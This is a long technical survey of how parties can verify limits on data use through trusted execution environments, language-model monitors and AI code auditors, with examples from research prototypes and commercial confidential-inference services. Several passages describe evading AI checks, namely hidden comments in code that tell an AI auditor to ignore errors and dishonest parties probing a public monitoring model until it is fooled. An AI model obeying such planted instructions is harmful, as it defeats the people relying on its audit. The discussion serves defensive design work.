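CAT's designers chose most of its policies, whereas in 2cVM, by Thijsman and colleagues, the parties write their own rules in a document called the Commitment Manifest. It lists the participants, the programs and data each will supply, the permitted connections between programs, and who may receive each output. The clinic's manifest could allow the provider's program to read X-rays and name the clinic as the only recipient of the results.

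The system uses AMD's version of a protected virtual machine. Inside it is an attestation agent, a program that applies the manifest, and the process has three stages:

1. **Locking.** One party sends the agreed manifest to the agent, which rejects any attempt to replace it. Changing the rules requires a full reset.
2. **Checking and submission.** Each party asks for an attestation. The chip signs a report on the software in the virtual machine and on a public key that the agent has just created. The agent signs the manifest with the matching private key, so the parties can confirm that the expected software holds the expected rules. The provider then submits its program, and the clinic submits its X-rays. The agent quarantines the program and discards it if it asks for access that the manifest does not grant.
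3. **Execution.** The agent connects the programs as the manifest prescribes and runs them in WebAssembly sandboxes. Each party can collect only the outputs that the manifest assigns to it.

An ordinary attestation identifies the software that started. 2cVM also commits to which programs and connections that software will later allow. Thijsman and colleagues contrast 2cVM with Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, a Microsoft service in which the participants can vote to change the rules. With 2cVM, the clinic can send its X-rays knowing that nobody can amend the manifest while the X-rays are there.

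The clinic and the provider have to trust the agent, the WebAssembly software, the virtual machine's operating system and AMD's hardware, but they do not have to read each other's programs. Thijsman and colleagues say the agent must be open source or otherwise auditable by all the parties.

The tests of 2cVM ran on a server with a 16-core AMD EPYC processor. The table compares 2cVM's running times with those of the same task run as an ordinary program in an ordinary virtual machine.

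| Task | Running time in 2cVM |
|---|---|
| Multiplying a matrix by a vector | 6.2% longer |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 14% longer |
| Reading through a whole database | About 1.5 times as long |
| Adding or looking up database entries | About twice as long |

Most of the overhead comes from the sandbox. Once the digit-recognition program was in it, AMD's memory protection added only 2% to the running time. The sandbox's overhead depends on how a program uses memory. Reading memory in order was as fast inside the sandbox as outside it, but jumping around a large area was much slower inside. WebAssembly also rules out some arithmetic shortcuts, and an ordinary program that used them recognized the digits in less than half the time that 2cVM took.

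For comparison, Thijsman and colleagues ran the matrix multiplication with fully homomorphic encryption, which computes directly on encrypted data and does not need a TEE. The multiplication took about 100,000 times as long as in 2cVM.

Thijsman and colleagues describe the guarantee as "one of access control, not information-flow control". The manifest determines which channels exist but not what a program puts into them. If the clinic allowed the provider to receive a count of inferences, a dishonest provider's program could write part of an X-ray into the file meant for the count. They propose that the data's owner supply output filters, which would inspect each output before its release. A filter for the clinic might accept only a whole number up to 1,000. They leave these filters to future work, along with the problem of programs that send signals by pausing.

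The prototype is not ready for a real clinic. It does not verify the participants' identities or encrypt their connections, and Thijsman and colleagues have not had it formally audited. The parties could write "only for diagnosis" into the manifest, but even in a finished version the agent would enforce only the entries about access and outputs.

A clinic can't always keep its data away from the provider in this way. Companies that host large AI models often monitor requests for misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon. The company could instruct the same software to look for people's political views, and the client would have no way to tell.

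*Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute* (ICML 2026) proposes a remedy in which the company and its client both sign a monitoring plan. An open-source language model carries out the plan inside a TEE, and both parties must sign again to change the scope. Rinberg (2026) describes this scheme in more detail in the blog post *Auditor in a Box* and links to a working prototype.

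Some clients ask for zero data retention, which means the company does not keep their messages. The company then can't detect a dangerous pattern spread over many harmless-looking messages. In Rinberg's version, the company keeps the messages but encrypts them so that only the TEE can read them.

The plan sets out each input, step and output, including the exact wording of the instructions to the language model. In Rinberg's example, the TEE first checks the company's question against a published monitoring policy and stops if the question is out of scope. Otherwise, the language model uses the messages to answer the question. Ordinary software then scans the answer for personal details, and the answer is released only if it passes a final check against the policy. The parties can limit the output to one bit per run, so that even a misbehaving model cannot reveal more.

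The plan comes closer to limiting use than the manifest does, because it fixes the question as well as the recipient. If the clinic signed a plan limited to questions about weapons, the company could not use the monitoring system to study the patients' fractures. But the plan covers only the monitoring. The company's main model has to read an X-ray before the company encrypts the record, so the clinic has to trust the company not to keep another copy.

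Rinberg makes a related point about audits, that proof a company ran an approved check does not show that it isn't running others elsewhere. The suggested solution is an outside auditor with wide access to the company's systems who returns periodically, but this brings back a trusted third party. A reader of the post added that either party could tamper with its data before submitting it.

The language model can also make mistakes. Rinberg proposes letting a client appeal by submitting further evidence to the TEE, with a public record of appeals that would expose anyone who kept trying small changes until one worked. Deliberate deception is harder to prevent. Because the model is public, a dishonest party can test messages on its own copy until one reliably fools the model. The prototype runs example plans in a real TEE, but Rinberg reports no timings or error rates.

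### AI models as code auditors

An AI model could also examine the provider's program on the clinic's behalf. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* that a sufficiently capable model could serve as the trusted third party in many kinds of dispute. The parties would agree on the model, its instructions, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model would run in an environment that released only the permitted outputs and kept nothing afterwards.

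One example from Shumailov and colleagues is an auditor for secret code. The client writes down its concerns, and a public model checks the secret parts of the program against them during attestation. They call the result a "soft guarantee", which is weaker than a cryptographic one because it depends on the model's judgment.

They did not test a code auditor. In their one relevant experiment, they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to check solutions to a puzzle on about 1,000 random networks. The puzzle was to color each network's points with three colors so that no two connected points had the same color. The model's accuracy was 35%, and it recognized only 14% of the correct solutions. Gemini 1.5 Flash is now far behind current models, so this result is weak evidence of how well an AI auditor would work today.

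Shumailov and colleagues identify a dilemma that better models would not remove. If the auditing model is public, the provider can test code on a copy until it finds some that wrongly passes. If the model is secret, the clinic can't fully verify through attestation which model did the audit.

Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built an AI auditor and tested it on real code. If the clinic and its provider used this system, the provider's code would stay on the provider's own computers, and a public auditing program would run in a TEE. An audit would work as follows:

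1. The provider hashes every file of its code and sends the auditor the list of hashes. If a file changes during the audit, the auditor stops.
2. The clinic checks an attestation to confirm that it is connected to the expected auditor.
3. An AI agent working for the clinic turns the clinic's concern into a series of simple questions.
4. For each question, the auditor lists, searches and reads the provider's files. It can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".
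5. The auditor and the provider sign a running hash of all their exchanges, so neither can later deny what the auditor read.
6. The clinic receives signed answers without reasons. The reasons go into a report that only the provider can decrypt, which it could produce in court.

The short answers protect the provider's secrets. A choice among four answers carries at most two bits of information, so a limit of 40 questions would cap the leak at 80 bits. That is too little to reveal a model's weights or a typical encryption key.

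Rowstron tested the system on the code for 21 published computer science papers. The code was public, but the test treated it as secret. For each paper, the clinic's role fell to an agent with five broad questions:

- Does the code implement the paper?
- Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from the code?
- Is the code complete and tested?
- Is it of production quality or prototype quality?
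- Is its cryptography correct?

Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes, almost all of it spent waiting for the AI model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

The system found that the code implemented the paper in 18 cases, partially implemented it in two, and did not implement it in one. When Rowstron paired each set of code with a wrong paper chosen at random, the system answered "no" to the first two questions every time. This test is fairly easy because a wrong paper usually describes something completely different. A harder case came up when Rowstron audited the system's own code against a draft of the paper. The system detected that the code did not yet include the limit on the number of questions described in the draft.

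The other three questions do not depend on the paper, so their answers should have stayed the same when the paper changed, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. (Rowstron describes the change as less than 20%, which is true only as a share of all 105 answers.) The answers about cryptography were especially unstable, with eight of the 21 changing, five of them from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. A clinic that asked whether a program encrypted its X-rays correctly would need more consistent answers.

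As a further check, Rowstron gave Google's coding tool Gemini CLI full access to the code and asked it the same questions. Its answers to the first two questions all matched the system's, but 11 of its other answers differed. In one case, the system had reported that the code was complete, but Gemini CLI found that the source files were empty. In three others, the system had reported problems with cryptography that Gemini CLI could not find. The matching answers are weaker evidence than they seem because both tools used Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini CLI had access to the system's verdicts.

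Rowstron acknowledges several weaknesses. The test computer had no suitable TEE, so the experiment simulated both the TEE and its attestation. The auditor also sent parts of the code to Google's model over the internet, so a provider would have to trust the model's operator with its secrets, and the attestation would cover the auditing program but not the model it relied on. A smaller model could run inside the TEE, but it would be less capable. Rowstron expects AI companies to offer their best models in TEEs before long.

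The provider could also hide instructions in its code, such as a comment telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron considers this impossible to prevent, because the auditor has to read the files. The system instead tries to deter it by making the provider sign a record that includes the hidden instructions. But the provider keeps that record and holds the key to the auditor's report, so the clinic might need a court order to see the evidence. The clinic could ask the auditor whether the code contains hidden instructions, but by then they might already have fooled the auditor.

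Unlike a sandbox, an AI auditor could check the provider's code against the diagnosis-only rule itself. The clinic could ask whether the program does anything with an X-ray that a diagnosis does not require. Neither Rowstron nor Shumailov and colleagues tested such a question, and the answer would apply only to the files the provider submitted. The clinic would need separate evidence that the program handling its X-rays came from those files and that no other program would receive the images. Even then, if the code stored X-rays, the auditor could not tell whether the provider planned to train on them.

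## Experiments on checking software after it has started

An audit of the provider's files and the hardware's measurement of a realm at startup each describe a program at one moment, but the clinic's agreement lasts for a year or 1,000 inferences. During that time, the realm may load new software or somebody may break into it. Even if nothing changes, the program might start copying X-rays on its 500th run. Since Siby and colleagues asked for better runtime attestation, several research groups have built prototypes that provide parts of it.

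### What a launch measurement leaves out

A distant party can learn a lot from a launch measurement of a small program that never changes, but a protected virtual machine contains a whole operating system. Mao and Chang (2026) point out in *PS-UIE* that the machine may later add modules to its kernel (the core of the operating system), start new services and run new code, so its state may no longer match the one the customer approved. Thijsman and colleagues add that cloud customers often get little or no information about the code that actually runs in their virtual machines.

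One response is to repeat the attestation. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network in which each protected virtual machine must attest again about every 72 minutes to remain eligible for work. This confirms that a genuine TEE is still running, but the launch measurement stays the same whatever the program has done since it started.

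### Arm's initial and extensible measurements

CCA keeps five measurements for each realm, numbered 0 to 4 in the documentation of Islet, an open-source project that implements CCA's realm firmware. Number 0, the realm initial measurement, is a hash of the code, data and configuration that the realm starts with, and it does not change afterwards. The other four are realm extensible measurements, which the realm can update while it runs.

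To use the initial measurement, the clinic or the provider has to know what value to expect. *Virtual Machine Attestation on Arm CCA* (2025), a talk at the FOSDEM software conference, presents a command-line tool that calculates the value without starting the realm. There is no standard Arm virtual machine, so the tool's user has to specify the virtual hardware and the order in which the host sets up the realm, as well as provide the image file.

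Arm's *Attestation and Measured Boot* (2022) explains that the Realm Management Monitor (RMM), the firmware that manages realms, stores both kinds of measurement and lets a running realm record new ones. The realm cannot simply overwrite an extensible measurement. The RMM combines the old value with the new entry and hashes the result:

new value = H(old value ‖ new entry)

The realm can then send a list of its entries along with its attestation report, and the recipient can recompute the hashes. If somebody has removed or changed an entry, the final value will not match.

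If the provider's image records every new program before running it, an intruder who gets the realm to load a malicious program cannot erase that program's entry afterwards. But the record contains only what the software in the realm adds to it, so if the intruder takes over the operating system in some other way, the later entries cannot be trusted. Mao and Chang raise this objection to Linux's standard system for recording what a machine runs. The clinic would also still rely on recording software that the provider wrote.

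Mao and Chang's own design, PS-UIE, keeps its monitor out of the operating system's reach by running it at the highest privilege level of an AMD protected virtual machine, which has up to four such levels. Before the operating system runs code from a program file, the monitor hashes the code, compares it with a list, allows or blocks it, and logs the decision. The design still works if an intruder has taken over the operating system. However, it relies on a trusted third party to prepare the software and approve the list, so it does not help two parties without one.

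### Firmware that fixes a realm's connections

*Sharing is caring* (Al Sadi, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) presents MICA, a system that restricts where a program can send data, so that nobody has to predict what the program will do. MICA extends the RMM and requires no new hardware. It is meant for services built from several realms whose owners distrust each other. Three of the researchers also worked on GuaranTEE.

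One of their examples is a service that checks videos for nudity. A gateway realm receives an encrypted video, decrypts it and passes it to a second realm, which converts the format. A third realm examines the converted video and returns the result to the gateway. Data can move only in this direction, and only the gateway can communicate with the outside world. In a similar arrangement for the clinic, a gateway would pass each X-ray to the provider's realm and collect the diagnosis. The clinic would have to trust the gateway but would not have to read the provider's program.

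Each realm starts without restrictions because it needs the host's help to boot. It then uploads a policy to the RMM, listing the memory it will share, the realms it will share it with, and whether each realm may read or write it. The RMM cuts off any other memory that the realm shares with the host. From then on, nobody can change the policy. MICA's policy resembles 2cVM's locked manifest, except that MICA enforces its rules from outside the virtual machine and lets programs run unmodified.

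A MICA policy can also require that a neighboring realm have no contact with the host and no connections beyond those listed. Without this requirement, the provider's realm could pass an X-ray to a neighbor with network access, even if its own direct connections were restricted. When a realm uploads its policy, the RMM follows the connections from realm to realm and checks that all the policies are compatible. If they are not, it terminates the new realm.

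A program could also hide information in its requests to the host. For each kind of request, the policy can let the request through, strip information from it, or block it. MICA does not prevent signals based on timing or on the processor's internal behavior.

The evidence is a single signed report on the whole group. It contains each realm's usual attestation, its policy, and a list of active connections. The clinic would need to see this report before sending an X-ray, because a realm that has not yet uploaded its policy is unrestricted. The report remains informative for as long as the group exists, because the policies cannot change. If somebody restarts a realm or restores it from a snapshot, the group becomes invalid and must form and attest again.

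MICA thus extends checking past launch, but only to connections. The report does not cover what a realm does with an X-ray internally or how many it has processed. Al Sadi and colleagues assume that each component does its advertised job. If the agreement allowed the provider to receive usage reports, the gateway would also have to ensure that they contained only usage data.

The researchers measured MICA's speed on a small Arm computer running OpenCCA, the software imitation of CCA. A realm took 2 to 4% longer to boot, and uploading and checking a policy took about 1.5 seconds. Attesting a group took 246 milliseconds for two realms and 598 for three. The time rises steeply because the prototype searches its table of shared memory inefficiently. Once connected, realms exchanged messages with 2.5 to 14.5 times less delay than when sending encrypted messages through the host's memory.

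MICA's developers tested its functions separately, in an emulator, where they built the video service and three versions of an AI agent with restricted network access. They also translated policies into a formal language so that a program could search for unintended paths to the host. They argue from the policies that a compromised video converter could not leak a video, but they do not report testing a malicious converter.

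### Inspecting a realm from outside

The isolation that protects a realm from its host also prevents the hypervisor from inspecting the realm for intruders. Someone who breaks in over the network could install a rootkit, which is software that hides an intruder's activity from the operating system's own tools. *RealmEye* therefore adds inspection code to the RMM, which can already read a realm's memory and the saved state of its processor.

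The RMM scans a realm just before letting it resume, so the realm is frozen during the scan. The realm's owner can request a scan, but the request passes through the hypervisor, which could warn the rootkit to undo its changes first. RealmEye's periodic mode avoids this by having the RMM choose when to scan. The hypervisor makes only its ordinary requests to run the realm and cannot predict which of them will trigger a scan.

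The researchers tested RealmEye on Arm's simulator with Diamorphine, a publicly available rootkit. Diamorphine hides programs by changing how the kernel handles certain system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. The test program disappeared from the realm's own list of running programs, but RealmEye found it by reading the kernel's internal list. RealmEye also checked the kernel's table of where the code for each system call is located, and flagged the two entries that Diamorphine had changed. It raised no false alarms on a clean system.

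The test covered only one rootkit, which leaves the kernel's internal list intact. A rootkit that also altered the list might be harder to find. The researchers report no test of the periodic mode. Reading the list took about 1.16 million simulated cycles with 50 programs running, and checking the table took 192 million because RealmEye first had to find it. The prototype encrypts its results with a fixed key, but a finished version would need to agree on a key through attestation.

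RealmEye detects tampering with the operating system, but the provider's program could breach the agreement by copying X-rays without changing the operating system. RealmEye also requires trust in the remote owner who reads the results, and its interface lets the owner read any part of the realm's memory. A provider with this access could read the clinic's X-rays, and a clinic with it could read the model. RealmEye therefore suits a single owner who rents a machine, but not two parties who keep secrets from each other.

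### A proof that a session followed the rules

A full record of what the provider's software did would be more useful to the clinic, but the provider may regard it as a trade secret. In *INTCC*, Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026) try to satisfy both sides by using a zero-knowledge proof to show that the record of a session complies with an agreed policy, without revealing the record. Crapis and Buterin proposed the same technique for prepaid credits.

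IntCC is for work in which a person gives commands as the program runs, such as exploring a dataset or fine-tuning a language model (training it further on new data). A launch measurement cannot cover commands that nobody has typed yet. For example, the clinic might let one of the provider's engineers analyze patient records inside a TEE. The engineer works in the controller, a part of the TEE that the clinic does not have to trust. The records stay in the runtime, another part, whose software the attestation covers. The controller holds only random reference numbers that stand for the data, and it passes the engineer's commands to the runtime, which carries them out.

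The runtime gives every piece of data one of five labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| H | Raw data that must stay inside |
| T | Data that still needs masking, such as the removal of identifying details |
| A | Results that still need averaging over many records |
| N | Averages that still need random noise |
| L | Data that may leave |

A result takes the most sensitive label among its inputs, so combining a raw record with public data produces a result labeled H. Only functions on an approved list can lower a label. If the engineer asks to see something with any label except L, the runtime returns another reference number or rejects the request.

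For each command, the runtime records the operation, the labels before and after, whether an approved function lowered a label, whether the result left the runtime, and whether the command was allowed. At the end of the task, it hashes the whole record τ to produce a commitment C, a short value that ties it to that record without disclosing it. The runtime places C in the attestation report and then proves in zero knowledge that it has a record τ for which

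SHA-256(τ) = C, and τ obeys the label rules.

The clinic checks the attestation to confirm that C came from the expected runtime, then checks the proof against C without seeing the engineer's commands. The engineer can hash their own copy of the record and compare it with C to check whether the cloud company dropped or replaced any commands. VECODI's signed proof of execution, by comparison, covers a single inference by a program known in advance.

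The proof does not show that the record is truthful. That depends on the runtime, so somebody has to vet that code. The runtime includes IntCC's core, which is about 3,200 lines of Python, and large libraries such as PyTorch that process the data. Bing and colleagues assume that the TEE's hardware isolation holds and do not claim to stop leaks through timing or competition for the machine's resources.

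Bing and colleagues tested IntCC on a server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU, comparing it with the same work in a single trusted execution environment (TEE). Fine-tuning models with about 7 billion parameters on 1,000 examples took about 4.5% longer. With 10,000 examples the overhead fell below 1%, because the fixed delays made up a smaller share of the total time. Data analysis took between 6.3% and 16.6% longer, depending on the software. Each proof took about 9 seconds to generate, which they say could become a bottleneck if audits were frequent.

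They also posed as a dishonest engineer who tried to print, save and transmit raw data, and the runtime blocked every attempt. When they made a simulated cloud company skip some training steps, the mismatched hash revealed the omission.

The approved functions are a weaker point. In a test on 5,000 text samples, the function that masks identifying details missed about 4% of the items it should have caught. The results cover events, buildings, places, products and times, but not people's names. If the function missed a detail in a patient's record, the proof would still be valid because the engineer had used an approved function.

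The label rules also do not cover what data is used for. Bing and colleagues designed IntCC with training as one of its main uses. If the clinic had agreed only to diagnosis, the engineer could still train a new model on its records, obey every label rule and obtain a valid proof.

### Evidence that comes with its own checking software

Each new kind of evidence needs software that can check it. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues designed TrustMee so that the attested machine can supply this software along with the evidence. The party checking the evidence, which they call the verifier, runs the software in a WebAssembly sandbox.

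One of their examples uses evidence from ReCFA, an earlier system that records the jumps a program makes between parts of its code. The supplied code replays the jumps and compares them with a map of those the program is supposed to make. A mismatch may mean that an attacker has diverted the program. This checks behavior after launch, but it would not expose a program written to copy X-rays, because the map would include the jumps used to copy them.

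A dishonest machine could supply code that approves everything. TrustMee prevents this by having the verifier identify the code independently. The verifier hashes the code, checks any signature, and includes the hash and the signer's public key in its own signed result. A policy specifies which hashes or signers are acceptable for each kind of evidence. The supplied code cannot influence which policy applies. If it could, code from an unknown author could report that it had checked an Intel TEE, and the verifier would apply the rules for Intel TEEs.

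The sandbox protects the verifier from the supplied code, which cannot reach the key used to sign the results or interfere with other checks, and can use only a limited amount of computing. The code can access the network only if someone the verifier trusts has signed it. Signatures expire, which limits how long a machine can keep supplying an old version with a known flaw.

TrustMee cannot detect when approved code is wrong, and Sadri Sinaki and colleagues do not say how to decide which signers to trust. For evidence about a chip, they expect the signer to be the chip's maker. For evidence about the provider's own program, the clinic and the provider would have to find a signer they both accept, which is a smaller version of the trusted-verifier problem. The ReCFA example also has no link to hardware, which TrustMee records explicitly in its result.

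Checking AMD evidence took 3.67 times as long in TrustMee as in Trustee, the existing system the researchers built it on. When they moved the cryptography out of the sandbox, it took 1.47 times as long, a difference of less than 3 milliseconds. TrustMee was 3.3% faster than Trustee for Intel's TDX and 6.7% faster for SGX, but only because it used a faster library. That library ran about three times as fast outside the sandbox as inside it. The researchers say TrustMee could support CCA, but they did not build a component for it.

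### Progress on the two features that Siby and colleagues requested

The first feature was policy enforcement in the architecture, which MICA provides for connections. The RMM applies the rules, so the provider's code cannot waive them after the clinic has sent its X-rays. But MICA's policies cannot count inferences or stop a realm on a certain date, so the quota and the end date would still depend on code inside the realm, a fresh count and a reliable clock.

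The second feature was better runtime attestation. With MICA, the RMM adds a hash of the checked policy to the realm's extensible measurement, so the clinic does not have to rely on the provider's code for that entry. The improvement is small because the entry describes what the realm may do, not what it has done. IntCC records what happened, and both sides can check the record without exposing their secrets. However, IntCC exists only on AMD hardware, and software inside the TEE writes the record.

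MICA and RealmEye also depend on changes to the RMM, which is part of the device's firmware. A clinic could not make these changes to an ordinary CCA device itself; the device's maker would have to adopt them. The clinic and the provider would then have to trust the enlarged firmware.

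## Deployed services and reviews of what clients can verify

Google already runs a service that combines several ideas from these prototypes, including attested programs, fixed rules about data and a count that the operator cannot easily reset. The service is meant to show Google how people use its AI features without letting it read any one person's data. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and assumes that the operator, Google itself, might try to read the data or interfere with the processing, as the clinic fears its provider might.

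### Google's private analytics

In one application, the system sorts transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic. It works as follows:

1. Google publishes the source code of every program that may handle the transcripts and records each approved program in a public log. Anyone can rebuild the programs and compare the hashes.
2. A user's phone gets an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in a TEE. The phone checks that the log contains this version of the key service.
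3. The phone encrypts the transcript and tags it with an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the transcript, the order in which they run and some of their privacy settings. The phone checks that the policy is in the log too.
4. The phone uploads the encrypted transcript to ordinary storage.
5. When a program asks for the transcript's key, the key service checks the program's attestation against the policy and releases the key only if they match.
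6. The programs combine many transcripts, add random noise and release only the totals.

The log stops Google from secretly giving one user a strict policy and another a lax one, because both would have to appear in public. Outsiders can check the log without Google's cooperation.

The noise provides differential privacy, which limits how much the results can reveal about a single upload. Let D and D′ be two sets of uploads that differ in one upload only. A program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set R of possible results,

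P[M(D) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ R] + δ

When ε and δ are small, the results look almost the same whether or not the program included a particular transcript. The access policy fixes both numbers, so Google cannot reduce the noise after the phone has uploaded the data. But the guarantee covers each upload separately, so somebody who uploads many transcripts has weaker protection overall.

The policy also limits how many results each upload may contribute to. This quota on the operator's use of the data raises the same freshness problem as the clinic's inference quota. The key service keeps the count in the same database as the decryption keys, and it holds copies of that database in the memory of several TEEs. If Google restarted them all to wipe the count, it would also lose the keys and could no longer read the old uploads. A single machine in a clinic could not use this solution, since it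 loses its memory whenever somebody switches it off.

The policy does not fix what Google asks about each transcript. A small language model, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, reads the transcripts inside the TEE, following instructions that Google supplies when the program runs. Cheu and colleagues leave these instructions out of the policy because the privacy guarantee holds whatever they are. Google could therefore switch from asking about topics to asking about political views, and would still receive only noisy totals. If the clinic's provider used such a system, it could not read any patient's X-ray, but it could study the clinic's patients as a group for purposes the clinic had never agreed to.

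Cheu and colleagues also say that enforcement of the time limit on stored data "is not verifiable". The key service erases each key after its expiry date, and then nobody can read the data. But the service has no trusted clock. It uses the time that Google's computers report and stores the latest time it has received, so the clock cannot run backward.

Google has a reason to report the time accurately. If it set the clock far back, phones would treat the new keys as already expired and upload nothing. If it set the clock far ahead, phones would reject the keys as not yet valid, and the key service would erase the data it already had. These incentives depend on Google wanting new uploads, so an operator that had collected enough data could presumably stop the clock and keep the old keys.

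The operator could also try to learn about one person's upload by surrounding it with fake ones. Suppose the system limits how many categories each upload may count toward, and sets the limit at the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload. The operator adds 99 fake uploads to Alice's, of which 82 belong to one category and 17 to two. The 83rd value in order is then 1 if Alice's upload belongs to one category and 2 if it belongs to two, so the limit reveals which is true. The system prevents this by adding noise to this calculation as well.

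It does not yet prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of the encrypted data or the time a program takes to run. Cheu and colleagues also assume that the chip maker is independent of the analytics operator and does not collude with it, which would not hold for a company that made the chips for its own service.

### Who can change the rules

A phone in Google's system attaches the policy to a transcript when uploading it, so Google cannot loosen the rules for that transcript afterwards. The policy can list several versions of a program, which allows some updates.

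Microsoft's Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, which let organizations process their data together, are more flexible. Thijsman and colleagues explain that each clean room has a specification listing its data sources, permitted applications, permitted destinations for results and outside connections for oversight. A separate governance service keeps the specification on a distributed ledger, a record that several computers maintain together. A consensus or an administrative vote can change the specification, for instance to admit a new application.

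A clinic that sent X-rays to such a room would know the rules at the start, but its later protection would depend on the voting process for changing them. With a veto, the clinic could stop the provider from adding a program that trains on the X-rays. If an administrator or a majority could decide, the rules might change without the clinic's consent while its data was inside.

The specification also restricts communication with the outside world more than it restricts activity inside the room. According to Thijsman and colleagues, all the applications inside appear to have access to each other's data, and the containers separating them are a weaker barrier than the sandboxes in 2cVM. They designed 2cVM as an alternative, so this is a competitor's assessment.

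### Confidential inference from AI companies

Google's analysts need only totals, but a clinic wants a diagnosis for each patient, and the model has to read the whole X-ray to provide one. Cryptography could in principle still hide the image from the provider, but it can be slow. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open design for running language models in TEEs, reports that a cryptographic system called THOR runs at about 0.2 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word). At that rate, a 500-token report would take more than 40 minutes.

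Several large companies have built services on TEEs. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles the more demanding AI tasks from Apple's devices, and a similar Meta service for WhatsApp. Cheu and colleagues note that these services differ in how much outsiders can inspect and how far they must trust the operator. *OpenPcc* describes the privacy guarantees of Google's similar service, Private AI Compute, as difficult to verify, although the code for Google's analytics system is public.

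Some privacy advocates remain unconvinced. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) start from the principle that only the participants in an encrypted conversation should have access to its contents.

Companies that sell AI models to businesses have usually promised zero data retention. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, objects that customers get no evidence that the software enforces this policy. After an investigation in November 2026 found privacy failures at several model hosts, the reseller OpenRouter stopped listing 125 of their services as eligible for zero-retention requests.

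OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026) introduces Private Safety Processing, which looks for signs of misuse across many related requests. The customer keeps the content on its own infrastructure, or OpenAI stores it in encrypted form and the customer controls the keys. Automated systems examine the content and send OpenAI only the type and severity of any problem. OpenAI's staff cannot read the content unless the customer shares it. The exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI still keeps for manual review.

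A clinic that controlled the keys could cut off access to the stored copy of its X-rays, but, as in Rinberg's monitoring scheme, it would still have to take OpenAI's word that no other copy existed. The announcement does not mention attestation or any other way for a customer to check.

OpenAI's newer product, Private Inference, is meant to protect data while the model is using it. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced it on September 29 and began a pilot with a few customers on November 25. Prompts and answers stay encrypted as they pass through isolated hardware that can attest to its state. *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the product as an alpha version with no published price.

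The same report covers a scheme Anthropic announced in September 2026. Customers store their data in their own cloud accounts under their own keys, and automated monitoring sends its findings directly to them without review by Anthropic's staff. The scheme is free apart from the cloud company's charges, and Anthropic planned to make it fully available in the autumn. Like OpenAI's August announcement, it mainly gives customers control over stored data.

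Anthropic has also published a design for confidential inference, in which a keyserver gives decryption keys only to environments it trusts. Anthropic writes that the decision about what to trust "ultimately rests on the keyserver", so a clinic would want to know who runs the keyserver and who approves the software it trusts. Anthropic is considering having other parties validate the code and manage independent keyservers. In Google's analytics system, the key service runs in a TEE and outsiders can read its code, which leaves less to the operator's discretion.

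Cohere, a Canadian AI company, offers confidential inference in its Model Vault product. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reports that Cohere plans to publish all the software that serves the model so that independent auditors can check that it does not record or leak data. Until Cohere publishes it, customers have little basis for judging what the software does.

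A TEE can also protect a provider and its clients from the cloud company that hosts them both, which is an easier problem. Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2024), in *Fortify Your Foundations*, distinguish intruders from a cloud company that deliberately breaks its contract, for example by training on customers' data or replacing the model with a cheaper version. A model provider can guard against such a company by checking an attestation of its own software. But Chrapek and colleagues assume that the end user trusts the model provider, as a patient trusts a hospital, whereas the clinic doesn't trust its provider.

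Performance overhead is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Chrapek and colleagues ran versions of Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters in Intel's trusted execution environments with less than 10% overhead. NVIDIA says that attestation typically happens once, at start-up, and adds no delay to individual requests. The clinic would therefore get this evidence with little overhead, but the evidence covers only the launch.

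### What outside auditors found

Several smaller companies already sell inference in TEEs and publish much of their software, so outsiders can try to verify their promises. Miller (2026) reviews the results in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*. In November 2026, two of these companies reported security breaches, neither of which required breaking the hardware. At one, the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the TEE's protection. At the other, the TEE worked as intended, but the software inside it had a flaw.

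Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, from 2025, and of no rewards for reporting flaws in it. Volunteers and other outsiders do most of the checking. The company teemoon, which makes an app for one of the services, reviewed dozens of versions of that service's software. It noticed one of the weaknesses as early as August but missed two others that the attackers also needed. A separate problem in a reseller's encryption went unnoticed in four volunteer reviews, including Miller's.

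These reviews were possible because the companies publish their code and attestations. Public logs also let an auditor check later what software was running on a particular day, which an ordinary promise of zero retention does not allow. But the auditors missed some of these flaws even though they had all the evidence needed to find them, and a clinic with no security staff would probably do worse.

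An attestation can also be accurate even though the system it describes is untrustworthy. *Is private inference real yet?*, a checklist of private inference services, gave one service its lowest rating after finding that the approved software itself gave the company's operators a way into the system.

### Ansari's ratings

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) surveyed what the largest providers offer and rated twenty mechanisms for governing AI models in use: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Ansari based the ratings on academic papers and the documentation of Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as of May 2026, and chose the more cautious rating whenever the evidence was unclear.

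Fifteen mechanisms received the top rating, "currently deployable". That rating means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology commercially, not that a regulator or a client could rely on it. Two mechanisms were rated "near-term", about two to three years away. Two needed five to ten years of research, and one was speculative. The table shows the ratings most relevant to a usage agreement.

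| Mechanism | Rating | Which party it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the tokens in each request | Currently deployable | Provider, which keeps the count |
| Limiting how fast a client can send requests | Currently deployable | Provider |
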